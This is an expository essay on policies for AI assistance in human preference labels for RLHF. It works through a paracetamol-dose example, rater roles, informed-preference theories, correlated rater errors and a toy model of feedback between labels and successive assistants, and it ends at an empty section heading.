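# Prohibiting, disclosing and modeling AI assistance in human preference labels

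## Preference labels, kinds of AI assistance, and three policies

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one of two outputs of an AI system is better than the other. Companies that build chatbots pay raters to make many such judgments, then train their systems to produce more outputs like the ones the raters chose. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have usually assumed that the recorded judgment is the rater's own. But a rater can now show both outputs to a chatbot and ask which is better, so a developer who buys preference labels has to decide whether to forbid this or to permit it and keep track of it.

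The question arose when raters gained access to general-purpose chatbots, at about the time that the outputs they judge became harder to assess. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, rely on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) to produce text. They also cite a study in which 34 percent of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific reported using LLMs for open-ended questions. Both figures concern writing, so they show that LLMs are available to these workers but are weak evidence of how often raters use them to choose between two answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, argue that checking quality gets harder as AI systems take on more complex tasks. They chose fact-checking for their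 experiments partly because human raters already struggle with it.

### From a rater's choice to a training signal

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer then combines their rankings, for example by majority. Next, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second AI system that can score any output. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't read the answers in this last step, so their earlier judgments affect the chatbot only through the reward model's scores. Those scores also affect how the chatbot answers questions that no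 rater saw.

Suppose someone with a headache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can take in a day. Answer A opens with sympathy, explains clearly how the drug works, wishes the user a quick recovery, and gives the daily maximum as 6 grams. Answer B reads, in full, "Maximum 4 grams in 24 hours. Wait at least four hours between doses." The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams. A rater who is not a pharmacist has to choose between a pleasant answer with a dangerous error and a curt but correct one.

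It is reasonable for a rater to care about tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what the technique teaches with two replies to a person who is panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one warm. Developers want qualities like warmth but cannot easily write them down as rules. In the medication question, however, the same concern for tone leads to the wrong answer.

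The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a rater will choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap.

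The developer fits the reward model by finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In Lambert's description, the developer takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each recorded choice, and minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the loss is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than one that agrees.

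If 100 raters judge the medication pair and 73 choose A, the best-fitting score gap for this pair alone is about 1 in A's favor, and training will push the chatbot toward answers like A. If an assistant points out the wrong dose and only 27 still choose A, the gap is about 1 in B's favor. A faulty assistant that moved the same 46 raters from B to A would shift the gap just as far in the other direction. Assistance matters to training because the formula has no term for how a rater reached the choice.

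The recorded choice also contains less information than it seems to. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any general sense, only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. A label for A therefore doesn't mean that 6 grams is safe, though training rewards the dose along with the tone. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels. Coyne observes that almost all of his analysis also applies to these methods. The question of assistance applies to them too, since they still train on the labels.

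### The ladder of assistance

"AI assistance" covers very different kinds of help, which it is useful to order by how much of the judgment they take over. In research on automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that machines can take over four broad classes of function: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Jain and colleagues similarly built a rating assistant with layered output (search results, selected evidence, reasoning, judgments, a confidence score) and showed different layers to different groups of raters. Adding language help at the low end and full delegation at the high end gives six kinds of assistance.

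Translation and grammar help affect the rater's judgment least. From a translation, a rater with weak English can learn that B tells the user to wait four hours between doses, but not whether 6 grams is too much. A translation can still affect the judgment if it softens B's tone, which is part of what the rater is supposed to compare. Grammar help matters mainly when a project asks raters to write down their reasons. Researchers seem relaxed about it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues on free-text data, 22 of 120 respondents named editing or polishing language as an acceptable use, more than named any other partial use.

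With search, the rater asks the questions and decides which pages to trust. A rater who looks up the daily limit will probably find the 4-gram figure on a health service's page within a minute. But the rater must first think to check the dose, and A's fluent explanation gives little reason to. Developers often welcome this kind of help. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with three to five raters for each item, encouraged raters to search the internet. A search engine that prints an AI-written answer above its results, however, belongs at a higher level of AI assistance.

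The third kind of help is evidence-only assistance, in which the AI system searches for and selects passages, and the rater sees sources or quotations without any reasoning or verdict from the system. Jain and colleagues showed raters word-for-word quotations of a couple of sentences, with the address of each page, and warned them that a genuine quotation could still be irrelevant or insufficient. In the medication case, a line from a patient leaflet about the 4-gram limit would appear beside the two answers, and most raters would see the conflict with A. But that depends on which passages the system selects. If it instead quoted accurate passages on how paracetamol relieves pain, A would look well supported.

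A critique goes further and comments on the answers themselves. It might point out that A's figure exceeds the usual limit by 2 grams and that B ignores the user's headache. CriticGPT is a well-known model that writes critiques for raters. A critique need not name a winner, and the rater still has to weigh A's wrong dose against B's cold tone. But a critique that lists a serious fault in one answer and only a trivial fault in the other comes close to naming a winner.

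Verdict assistance shows the rater which answer the AI system favors, usually with reasons and sometimes with a confidence score. For the medication pair it might read "B is better, because a dosing error outweighs tone (confidence 90 percent)". The rater can disagree, but is now checking the AI system's verdict instead of comparing the two answers. How the verdict is displayed probably matters too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment in which crowdworkers tagged quotations, arranged its conditions on a "sliding scale of assistance". One group saw no suggestions, another saw a plain list of tags suggested by an AI system, and the group with the strongest prompt saw the suggested label highlighted in color.

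With the most extensive kind of assistance, the rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice. If the chatbot has the paracetamol limit right, the label will favor B, which is correct on the facts. But the developer could have gotten the same label directly from the chatbot. Many developers now openly use AI systems to produce preference data at scale, and Lambert reports that in academic work such data performs about as well as human data. He also reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and estimates that a smaller contract for it costs roughly $500,000. A developer who pays that and receives delegated labels has paid the price of human data for AI data, which is cheaper.

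The ladder shows how much of the judgment an assistant takes over better than it shows which part. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a project in which an LLM wrote, for every item, a list of the qualities a good response should have and a guideline for deciding that particular comparison. Raters judged by these and could edit them. A guideline for the medication pair might state that accuracy outranks tone in questions about doses. It would give the rater no verdict and no facts about either answer, but it would decide the comparison for anyone who knows the 4-gram limit. The LLM would have done the weighing and left the facts to the rater, whereas an assistant that selects evidence supplies facts and leaves the weighing to the rater.

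### Three policies

How much a developer can do about assistance depends on whether there is a record of it. Provided assistance is help that the developer builds into the rating interface, so the system logs it automatically. In the main round of experiments by Jain and colleagues, each of the nine assisted groups saw one fixed version of the assistant, and the researchers knew exactly what had been on every rater's screen, although such a log does not record whether the rater read it. Declared assistance is help that the rater obtains elsewhere and reports. Undeclared assistance is help that the rater uses and does not report, whether or not it was forbidden. A rater can use more than one kind on the same item, for example by opening a chatbot in another tab while using an official evidence panel. A label made with only undeclared help looks the same in the dataset as an unassisted one.

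The first policy prohibits raters from consulting an AI system about the item, and the developer treats every label as unassisted. This assumption is only as reliable as the raters' compliance, and measures such as warnings or disabled copying reduce AI use but don't end it. The developer also has to specify the level of assistance at which the ban begins. Under a rule against "AI tools", a conscientious rater can't tell whether machine translation or the summary at the top of a search page is allowed.

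The second policy is to permit assistance and require disclosure. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that a useful declaration would include the tool, the kind of help, and how much the person relied on it. Some people disclose assistance without being asked. Of the 44 researchers in the survey who had noticed LLM use in their data, nine had learned of it from workers in this way. Declarations let a developer count the assisted labels, set them aside, or compare them with the rest. However, disclosure alone does not change training. If the developer trains one reward model on all the labels, a declared label affects the scores as much as any other.

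The third policy is to permit assistance, record it, and model its effect. The developer estimates how the help changed the labels and uses the estimate in training, by correcting some labels, giving them less weight, or using them only for some purposes. Suppose the records show that 73 of 100 unassisted raters chose A, while 27 of 100 raters with a critique did. The developer would know both numbers under the second policy, but the third also requires choosing which one the reward model should learn, or how to combine them. To make that choice, the developer must decide what the labels were meant to measure.

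Velutharambath and colleagues classify AI use as restricted, controlled or unrestricted, according to how much help the worker may have, whereas the three policies differ in what the collector does with knowledge of that help. "Controlled use" could therefore mean either disclosing or modeling. It was the most popular stance in their survey, in which 61 of 120 respondents named situations where LLM help is partly acceptable and 14 said it never is.

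Actual practice does not always fit one of these categories. Liu and colleagues let their raters use search engines, LLM assistants and specialized models for mathematics or code. They required a search wherever a task involved checking facts, strictly prohibited full reliance on LLMs, and held the rater responsible for the final choice. They still call the result "human annotation", so labels made with quite different degrees of AI assistance can share one name. They used these labels to choose the best version of the reward model, and as worked examples to guide a group of LLMs in labeling further pairs, in a stage that gathered about a million pairs in all. If an assistant had nudged the raters toward answers like A, the examples those LLMs followed would have reflected that influence.

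## What a preference label is supposed to record

If 73 of 100 unassisted raters prefer the answer with the 6-gram dose, those 73 labels are bad for a developer who wants the chatbot to give safe doses. They are good for a developer who wants to know how ordinary readers react to the two answers, because most ordinary readers would miss the error too. Showing the raters a critique would help the first developer but mislead the second.

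The target label is the judgment that a developer wants the collected labels to estimate. Until the developer chooses one, nobody can say whether assistance makes the labels better or worse. Coyne finds that developers rarely state their target explicitly. He distinguishes three possible roles for raters, extension, evidence and authority, and works out how each should affect how developers choose, instruct and check raters and combine their labels. He does not discuss AI help for raters, so the consequences for assistance are inferences from his account of these roles.

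### Three roles for the rater

In the extension model, raters try to answer as the designers would if they had the time. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they used 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing raters. In this model, designers who think a rater got an item wrong have no reason not to overrule the rater.

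Any assistance therefore seems welcome if it brings labels closer to what the designers would have said. The InstructGPT researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and an assistant that quoted the right paragraph of the rating guide would serve much the same purpose. Even verdict assistance would be acceptable if the developer had checked the assistant's verdicts against items the designers had judged themselves. But a chatbot that the rater opens in another tab may have been trained on another company's preferences, and a rater who follows it may be extending the wrong designers' judgment.

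In the evidence model, designers treat a rater's judgment as a reason to change their own minds. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts, such as whether a chatbot gives the correct medication dose, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers.

Raters need knowledge or expertise to judge facts, and an assistant that finds the patient leaflet gives a rater who is not a pharmacist some of a pharmacist's knowledge. But when several raters judge the same item, assistance can make each of them more accurate and their majority vote less accurate. Coyne notes that Condorcet's jury theorem can support a majority vote on a factual question. If each rater is right more often than not, and the raters err independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. For example, if five independent raters are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 84 percent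 of the time. If all five instead always follow the same assistant, which is right 80 percent of the time, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time because the raters make the same mistakes.

Developers often check label quality by measuring how far raters agree, but this check would miss the influence of a shared assistant, which may be the only reason they agree. Coyne considers the check reasonable for factual questions, since agreement suggests that the raters are converging on a real standard.

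Some preference labels are instead evidence about a community's attitudes. A rater can provide this evidence by being a good judge of what other people think, or simply by belonging to a representative group, like a respondent in an opinion poll. An AI assistant that suggests answers to raters contaminates these labels, just as a pollster who suggested answers to respondents would no longer be measuring public opinion. This is true even if the assistant's information is accurate, because raters who have read the patient leaflet no longer represent a public that has not read it.

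The contamination is less clear when the developer has asked raters to estimate what most people would find offensive, because survey figures might improve the estimate. An LLM might also help. Coyne suggests that when an LLM judges whether a principle applies to an output, it draws on training data that may reflect community standards. But if raters bring that evidence into the dataset, the developer can't tell how much of the apparent public opinion came from the LLM.

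For Coyne, raters have authority when their judgments count because of who the raters are, whether or not those judgments track an independent standard. He doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. He thinks a group might have it, like a "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have consented, at least implicitly, to be bound by its decisions.

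Legislators have research staff, and jurors hear expert witnesses, without losing their right to decide. Raters with authority could therefore accept information from an assistant. They could not simply pass on its verdict, just as a jury could not copy a consultant's, because then the people with the right to decide would not have decided. In a trial, each side can present evidence and challenge the other's, but a developer who supplies the only assistant gains influence over raters whose authority depends on their independence from the developer. Coyne argues that choosing raters for their agreement with the designers, calibrating them with worked examples and overriding them when they deviate all suppress the independence that authority requires. An assistant trained on the company's preferences could have the same effect, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

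Coyne calls it misattribution when a developer's public account of the process doesn't match how the process works. He worries that a company could appear to hand some responsibility for harmful outputs to experts or the public while keeping control. AI assistance provides a new way to do this. A company could truthfully announce that a representative panel had made every choice, but leave out that its own model had recommended most of them.

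A developer can sometimes combine roles. Coyne thinks that authority and evidence go together fairly well, and cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to comply with juries both because juries tend to reach correct verdicts and because their members are randomly selected. Extension and factual evidence usually conflict because they involve different standards, unless the designers want the chatbot to get the facts right. They presumably do want that for doses, so the extension and evidence models both support factual help in the medication case.

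Many raters don't know which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions required raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Such raters would probably also use an assistant inconsistently. One might defer to its comments as company policy, while another might treat them as a stranger's opinion.

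### Actual and informed preferences

People often prefer things they would reject if they knew more, so a developer who only wants to know what people prefer must still choose between their actual preferences and the ones they would have if they were better informed. Philosophers and economists have debated which of the two matters, mostly while trying to explain what makes a person's life go well.

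In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi starts from preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. Because people also want things that are bad for them, he distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those that appear in a person's behavior, and they may come from factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning possible and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi argues that only true preferences should count toward social utility, and he excludes even true preferences if they are antisocial, such as those based on sadism or envy.

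Later, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi renamed the pair actual and informed preferences and gave an example close to the medication case. Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine without knowing that it doesn't work against his type. His informed preference is for the medicine that works, because he would ask for it if he knew the medical facts. Someone who corrects Ron's mistake helps him get what he wants, and the same seems true of an assistant that corrects a rater's mistake about paracetamol. But Harsanyi admits that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. An assisted label is therefore still an actual preference. It may be closer to the rater's informed preference, but calling it "informed" doesn't establish that it is closer.

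Richard Brandt, a moral philosopher, tried to specify how to turn one kind of preference into the other. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Brandt held that a thing is good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". People undergoing it confront their desires with the accepted science of their day, factual claims supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic, bringing each relevant item to mind vividly and repeatedly. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* summarizes the standard by calling a desire rational if it survives criticism by the relevant and available facts and logic.

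Brandt's demand for available information suits a rating project better than Harsanyi's demand for all information, because an assistant could plausibly supply much of what is available. But Brandt's demand for vividness is harder to satisfy than it looks. A rater can skim a note that 6 grams exceeds the limit without picturing what an overdose can do to the liver. Brandt also called his process value-free reflection and permitted only facts and logic in it, which excludes an assistant's opinion about which answer is better.

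Loeb (1995) illustrates why such theories appeal to people. He imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then learning that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. The desire vanishes, and the change looks like progress. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) bases a theory of what is good for a person on changes of this kind. Lonnie, a traveler abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no defects of practical reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so on this theory clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

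Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. This matters for chatbots because a fully informed person with a headache would already know the maximum dose and need neither answer. The useful question is which answer that person would want their uninformed self to receive, and it is surely not the one that recommends 6 grams. A rater is in a similar position, usually choosing for a user rather than for themselves. Factual help brings the rater a little closer to Lonnie-Plus advising Lonnie.

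The theories have serious critics. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind them as a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives, from which we could see what each would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable and that the limitations it removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For instance, someone who has spent a whole life in one village may value it in a way they no longer could after gaining vivid knowledge of a thousand other lives. Such knowledge would change the person who is supposed to judge. If different routes to full information change people differently, fully informed judges may disagree, with no single informed standpoint to settle the matter.

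A defender could accept this and reply that some options are incomparable. That may work in philosophy, but it fits badly with the Bradley–Terry model, which has to give each answer a score. The closest the model can get is to give both answers the same score, which means a tie. A small improvement to one answer would break a tie, but it might not settle a comparison between two answers that are good in unrelated ways.

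Sobel's objection is strongest for choices between whole ways of life. It is a weak defense of the 6-gram answer, because no plausible amount of further experience would make an informed user want that answer. So how much the objection matters for preference labels depends on the question the rater is considering.

An actual assistant also differs from Lonnie-Plus in that it supplies only some of the facts. Suppose someone truthfully tells Lonnie that he is dehydrated and that milk is mostly water, but doesn't mention that milk is hard to digest. Lonnie will now want the milk more than before, so the true information has moved his preference further from the informed one. The accounts of Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton justify correcting a preference in light of all the relevant facts, or at least all the available ones, but they don't imply that every true statement brings a person closer to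 an informed preference.

### A wrong dose, a warmer tone and a list of moral considerations

When an assistant points out that A's dose is wrong, it gives the rater what these accounts require, a factual claim that public evidence supports and the rater can check. A rater who then switches to B has changed their mind for much the same reason as Ron. Coyne's extension, authority and factual-evidence models would all permit the help. The help is a problem only if the developer wants to know how uninformed readers respond, for example to study which dangerous errors users fail to notice. This assumes that the assistant is right. If it wrongly tells the rater that 6 grams is safe, the claim has the same form but leaves the rater further from an informed preference.

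Now suppose both answers give the limit as 4 grams and differ only in tone, and the assistant tells the rater that the warmer one is better. The rater has no factual mistake to correct, so switching to the warmer answer means adopting the assistant's opinion. Nothing in Harsanyi's or Brandt's account makes the new preference more informed than the old one. Harsanyi also describes "spurious preferences," which some people claim because they think them fashionable or sophisticated, and may eventually convince themselves they have. A rater who defers to a confident assistant on tone could end up with such a preference.

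An assistant's advice that "the warmer answer is better" can be useful if the designers have decided that their chatbot should sound warm and the raters' job is to extend that decision. The advice then gives raters accurate information about what the designers want. If the assistant instead says that most users prefer warm replies, it is making a factual claim. That claim helps a rater who has to predict users' reactions, but it puts social pressure on a rater who has to report their own.

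The hardest case involves moral considerations. Suppose a user is caring for a mother with dementia, who keeps asking where her husband is, though he died two years ago. One answer advises the user to say he is at work and change the subject. The other advises telling her the truth, gently, each time she asks. A rater prefers the truthful answer because it is honest. The rater's AI assistant gives no verdict but lists points the rater hadn't considered: the mother may grieve each time as if hearing the news for the first time, she will probably forget the explanation, she always hated it when people lied to her, and the user may become too exhausted to care for her well. The rater switches to the answer that recommends a white lie.

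There is a good case for calling the new preference informed. Harsanyi's definition of true preferences requires careful reasoning as well as facts, and a rater with an hour to think might have come up with every item on the list. Railton notes that people begin to doubt a desire when they suspect that a few salient features have captivated them. This rater may have focused so much on honesty that they never thought of the mother's grief. Discarding the new label would mean choosing a hasty judgment over a more considered one.

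But the list did more than supply facts. In Harsanyi's model of reasoned preference, people deciding between two options judge which attributes are desirable, how much each matters, and which attributes each option has. Only the last of these is a factual question. What people find desirable depends on their attitudes, which are shaped by temperament, experience and social influences. When the assistant mentions that the mother always hated lies, it reports a fact but also suggests that her past wishes should count now that she has dementia, which many thoughtful people would dispute. Harsanyi adds that in real life people consider only the attributes they find particularly important. An assistant can therefore change a decision just by changing which attributes come to mind.

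No one can check the list for completeness the way a pharmacist could check the information about the dose, because its author must already have a view about what matters to decide what belongs on it. Another equally fair author might have included the mother's dignity or the effect of lying on the user's conscience, and the rater might then have kept the original choice. Sobel's worry about multiple informed standpoints applies here, because each list could lead the rater to a different preference with an equal claim to be informed. The rater may not have had a firm preference to begin with, since experiments have found that people's stated preferences are often unstable. In that case, the assistant would be helping to create the judgment that the developer meant to collect.

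The answer also varies among Coyne's models. If the raters are extending the designers' judgment, the list is acceptable as long as the designers would have considered the same points. If the developer is measuring community attitudes, the list's acceptability depends on whether the label is meant to record what people think now or what they would think after reflection. If the raters have authority, the list resembles a briefing, and the objection would be that it has only one author. On questions about harm, Coyne argues that a diverse group of raters is valuable because people in different situations notice different harms. Giving everyone the same list could alert the whole group to a neglected harm, but it could also distract some raters from a harm that only they would have noticed.

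One rough test is to give different raters lists written by different people, with the items in different orders. If most raters make the same choice whichever list they see, it is reasonable to treat that choice as their considered judgment. If their choices vary with the list, the labels mostly record what the list writers thought worth mentioning.

### Separate labels for fact and taste

Coyne mainly recommends dividing rating into separate dimensions and designing the process for each one according to the role raters should have. He gives four examples. Judging whether a medication dose is correct calls for factual evidence. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral is mainly a matter for extension, since there is no objectively correct tone and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. Judging whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular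 music calls for evidence about community standards. Whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election is, in Coyne's view, a matter for authority. The question has a factual answer, but he thinks refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

Rules about assistance could then also differ by dimension. By inference from Coyne's examples, raters checking a dose could use search and an assistant that supplies only evidence, while raters judging tone could consult an assistant that explains the company's guide. Raters reporting whether a lyric offends them would work without help. A representative panel judging political questions could receive briefings from several sources, but no verdict.

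A single overall preference label makes this impossible, because one set of rules has to cover everything that went into the choice. It also hides what the assistance changed. In the medication example, a critique reduced the number of raters choosing A from 73 to 27. Some of those who switched may have learned the correct limit. Others may have already known it and switched because the critique convinced them that accuracy matters more than warmth. Harsanyi's account clearly supports counting the factual correction as an improvement, but the change of priorities raises the same difficulties as the list of moral considerations. The 27 who stayed with A are just as hard to interpret. They may have disbelieved the critique, ignored it, or accepted it and still preferred the friendlier answer.

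If the developer had asked separately which answer gives the right dose and which has the better tone, much of this would be visible, and the developer could fit separate scores for fact and value. Coyne cites research in which labels for separate aspects outperformed overall ones. He also admits that separate processes require more computation, and that at some point adding more of them will not be worthwhile. Judgments of fact and tone may also be hard to separate. A rater who has just learned that the friendly answer recommends an overdose may no longer find it friendly, so help with the facts can affect a judgment of tone even when the assistant never mentions tone.

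Someone must still decide how much each dimension counts. A rater who marks B as more accurate and A as warmer hasn't said which answer the chatbot should give. Coyne replies that any process that produces a single reward contains such weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. He adds that his three models also apply to the choice of weights. If the designers are entitled to set the weights, they can write them into a guide and let an assistant explain it. If the public is entitled to set them, raters have to decide the weights themselves, and a critique that begins "a dosing error outweighs tone" gives them a weighting they were supposed to choose.

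## The case for prohibiting assistance

A developer who pays people to compare two answers, when an AI system would do it for less, presumably wants the people's own judgment. The argument for a ban is that preference labels should reflect human judgment, and an assistant mixes in some of an AI system's. Raters who use the same assistant are influenced in the same way, so collecting more labels doesn't average the influence out, and the developer can't remove it once the labels are in the dataset. A developer who accepts all of this has good reason to forbid assistance, but each step of the argument can be challenged.

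Published bans differ in what they forbid. Prolific has asked its participants not to use AI assistance tools or LLMs in studies. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, told some workers not to generate their summaries with ChatGPT or other AI models, and added that the researchers would be monitoring them. Liu and colleagues prohibited only full reliance on LLMs. A rater who read a chatbot's verdict on the medication pair and then thought it over would break Prolific's rule but not Liu and colleagues' rule.

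### Whether the judgment has to be human

Some labels clearly require human judgment. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to fully restrict LLM use in studies of attitudes, behavior or personal experience, and wherever cultural or demographic differences matter to the research question. An assistant that pulled all raters toward one answer would reduce those differences in the labels.

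The ban is harder to defend for questions of fact. If assisted raters reject the 6-gram answer more often than unassisted raters do, a ban makes the chatbot more dangerous, even though the labels reflect human judgment more closely.

The defender can reply that human labels are also a check on AI systems. Suppose the assistant and the chatbot in training come from the same company, and both give 6 grams as a safe dose. Most unassisted raters would miss the error, but the few who know the limit would object. An assistant could persuade those few that the dose is safe, and then no label in the dataset would contradict the error. This is a good reason to keep some labels unassisted, but a weaker reason to keep all of them unassisted, because 73 of 100 raters miss the error without help.

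Some kinds of help also add very little of an AI system's judgment to the label. Veselovsky and colleagues themselves warn against equating LLM use with cheating, and ask whether a text written with a spellchecker should count as synthetic. A ban on all AI tools would prohibit harmless help too.

The practical objection to allowing only translation is that a general-purpose chatbot doesn't always keep to the task. A rater who asks for a translation of answer A may also get a comment that the dose looks high, and can't then forget it. A translation-only rule is also hard for raters to follow on their two-hundredth comparison of the day. These problems are much less serious for a translation panel in the rating interface than for a chatbot opened in another tab, because the developer can restrict what the panel displays.

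### Why more raters may not help

Developers often collect several labels for an item in the hope that the raters' errors will cancel. Suppose n raters each score how much better one answer is than the other, and each score misses the target by some error. The errors average zero over many items, and the average squared error of one rater, the variance, is s². Let c be the correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if one rater's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if all raters err identically. The variance of the mean of the n scores is then

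s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the raters' errors, taking the average, and dividing by n². The square contains n terms that are each the square of one rater's error, averaging s², and n(n − 1) terms that are each the product of two different raters' errors, averaging cs².

With five raters, there are 5 variance terms and 20 covariance terms. If c = 0.1, the variance of the mean is (5 + 20 × 0.1)s²/25 = 0.28s². The variance for n independent raters would be s²/n, so these five are equivalent to about 3.6 independent raters. If a common assistant raises c to 0.6, the variance rises to 0.68s² and the five are equivalent to about 1.5. Even a hundred raters would only reduce the variance to 0.604s², equivalent to about 1.7 independent raters. In general the variance is s²[c + (1 − c)/n], so adding raters shrinks only the second term. The same formula holds for the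 share of raters who vote for A, provided that every pair of raters has the same correlation.

The values 0.1 and 0.6 are only examples. Veselovsky and colleagues found that LLMs make crowdworkers' text more uniform. Summaries that looked LLM-written had a similarity score of 45.6 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for those that looked human-written, based on the longest sequence of words that two summaries share. But similar wording does not show that errors are correlated, because a reliable assistant would also make labels more alike by making more of them correct.

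Unassisted raters also share errors. The friendly tone of answer A misleads most of them in the same direction, so c may already be high where the ban is supposed to keep it low. Assistance can also reduce s², the error of each individual rater. In the five-rater example, the assisted mean is more accurate if assistance cuts s² to less than 0.28/0.68, or about 41 percent, of its unassisted value. An assistant that displays the right page of a patient leaflet might well do that for questions about doses. It can't do so when the developer wants to know the rater's own taste, because the unassisted answer then has little error to remove. If only one rater judges each item, n is 1 and c drops out of the formula.

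But a reward model learns from many items at once, which gives a better argument for a ban than the formula does. Suppose an assistant slightly favors long answers. It will push labels the same way on thousands of items, and the reward model will learn to reward length. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that errors average zero. Adding more items, or more raters who use the same assistant, does not reduce a constant shift. Unassisted raters may have constant biases of their own, such as a preference for a warm tone, so the developer has to decide which bias is worse for the purpose.

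### What a developer can't undo

In the medication example, a critique raised the number of raters choosing B from 27 to 73 in 100. If the critique moved nobody from B to A, 46 of those 73 labels are due to it, and they look exactly like the other 27. The developer can't identify the 46 by asking the same raters again, because the raters now know about the dose.

An opponent of the ban will answer that the developer doesn't need to know which labels changed. The reward model fits proportions, so a developer who knows that the critique moved 46 raters in 100 can correct the proportion. This works if the developer has recorded who saw the critique and can compare their labels with those of raters who worked alone. Even a developer who intends to model assistance therefore needs to ban it on part of the project. The estimate may also not carry over to other items, since a critique that moves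 46 raters in 100 on a question about doses might move 5 on a question about poems. The claim that nobody can remove the influence is therefore too strong when assistance is recorded, though it is right about undeclared assistance.

### Labels that train the next assistant

Today's labels help train the model that will advise future raters, so an assistant's opinions could carry over to its successor. A toy model, with numbers invented for illustration, suggests that this effect need not build up without limit.

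Let h be the public's average view on some question and m the AI system's, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The question might be how acceptable it is to tell a white lie to a mother with dementia. Raters come from the public, so they start at h, and assistance moves their labels a share a of the way toward m. Members of the public use chatbots as well, which moves h a share b of the way toward m. The next AI system learns the labels perfectly:

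label = h + a(m − h)

new h = h + b(m − h)

new m = label

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the new gap between system and public is (a − b) times the old one. In each generation the public moves by b times the current gap. These moves add up to b(1 + (a − b) + (a − b)² + …) times the initial gap, so the public's view shifts permanently by b/(1 − a + b) of that gap.

Suppose the public starts at 40 and the AI system at 60, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The first labels average 46, and the public moves to 42. The next system starts at 46, 4 points from the public, which then moves to 42.4. The public eventually settles at 42.5, a shift of 12.5 percent of the initial gap of 20. If b = 0, assistance distorts a few generations of labels but has no lasting effect. The first labels still average 46, but the public stays at 40 and later systems move back toward it, to 41.8 and then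 40.5.

Under a fully effective ban, a = 0 and the first labels average 40. But with b = 0.1 the public still moves to 42, because a rule for raters doesn't stop anyone else from using a chatbot. The public then settles at about 41.8, a lasting shift of 9.1 percent. In this example the ban prevents only about a quarter of the shift. A ban matters much more if raters would otherwise delegate nearly the whole choice. With a = 0.9 and the same b, the lasting shift is 50 percent. With a = 1, each new system copies the last and the public drifts to 60.

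The model shows that circularity alone doesn't imply runaway influence, and that the public's own use of chatbots can matter more than what raters do. It can't show the actual sizes of a and b. It also leaves out everything else that changes public opinion, and because it tracks only an average, it wouldn't detect the disappearance of minority views. Nor does it show that the shift is bad, since some people would call it learning if the AI system's view is the better-informed one.

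### What AI providers' terms allow

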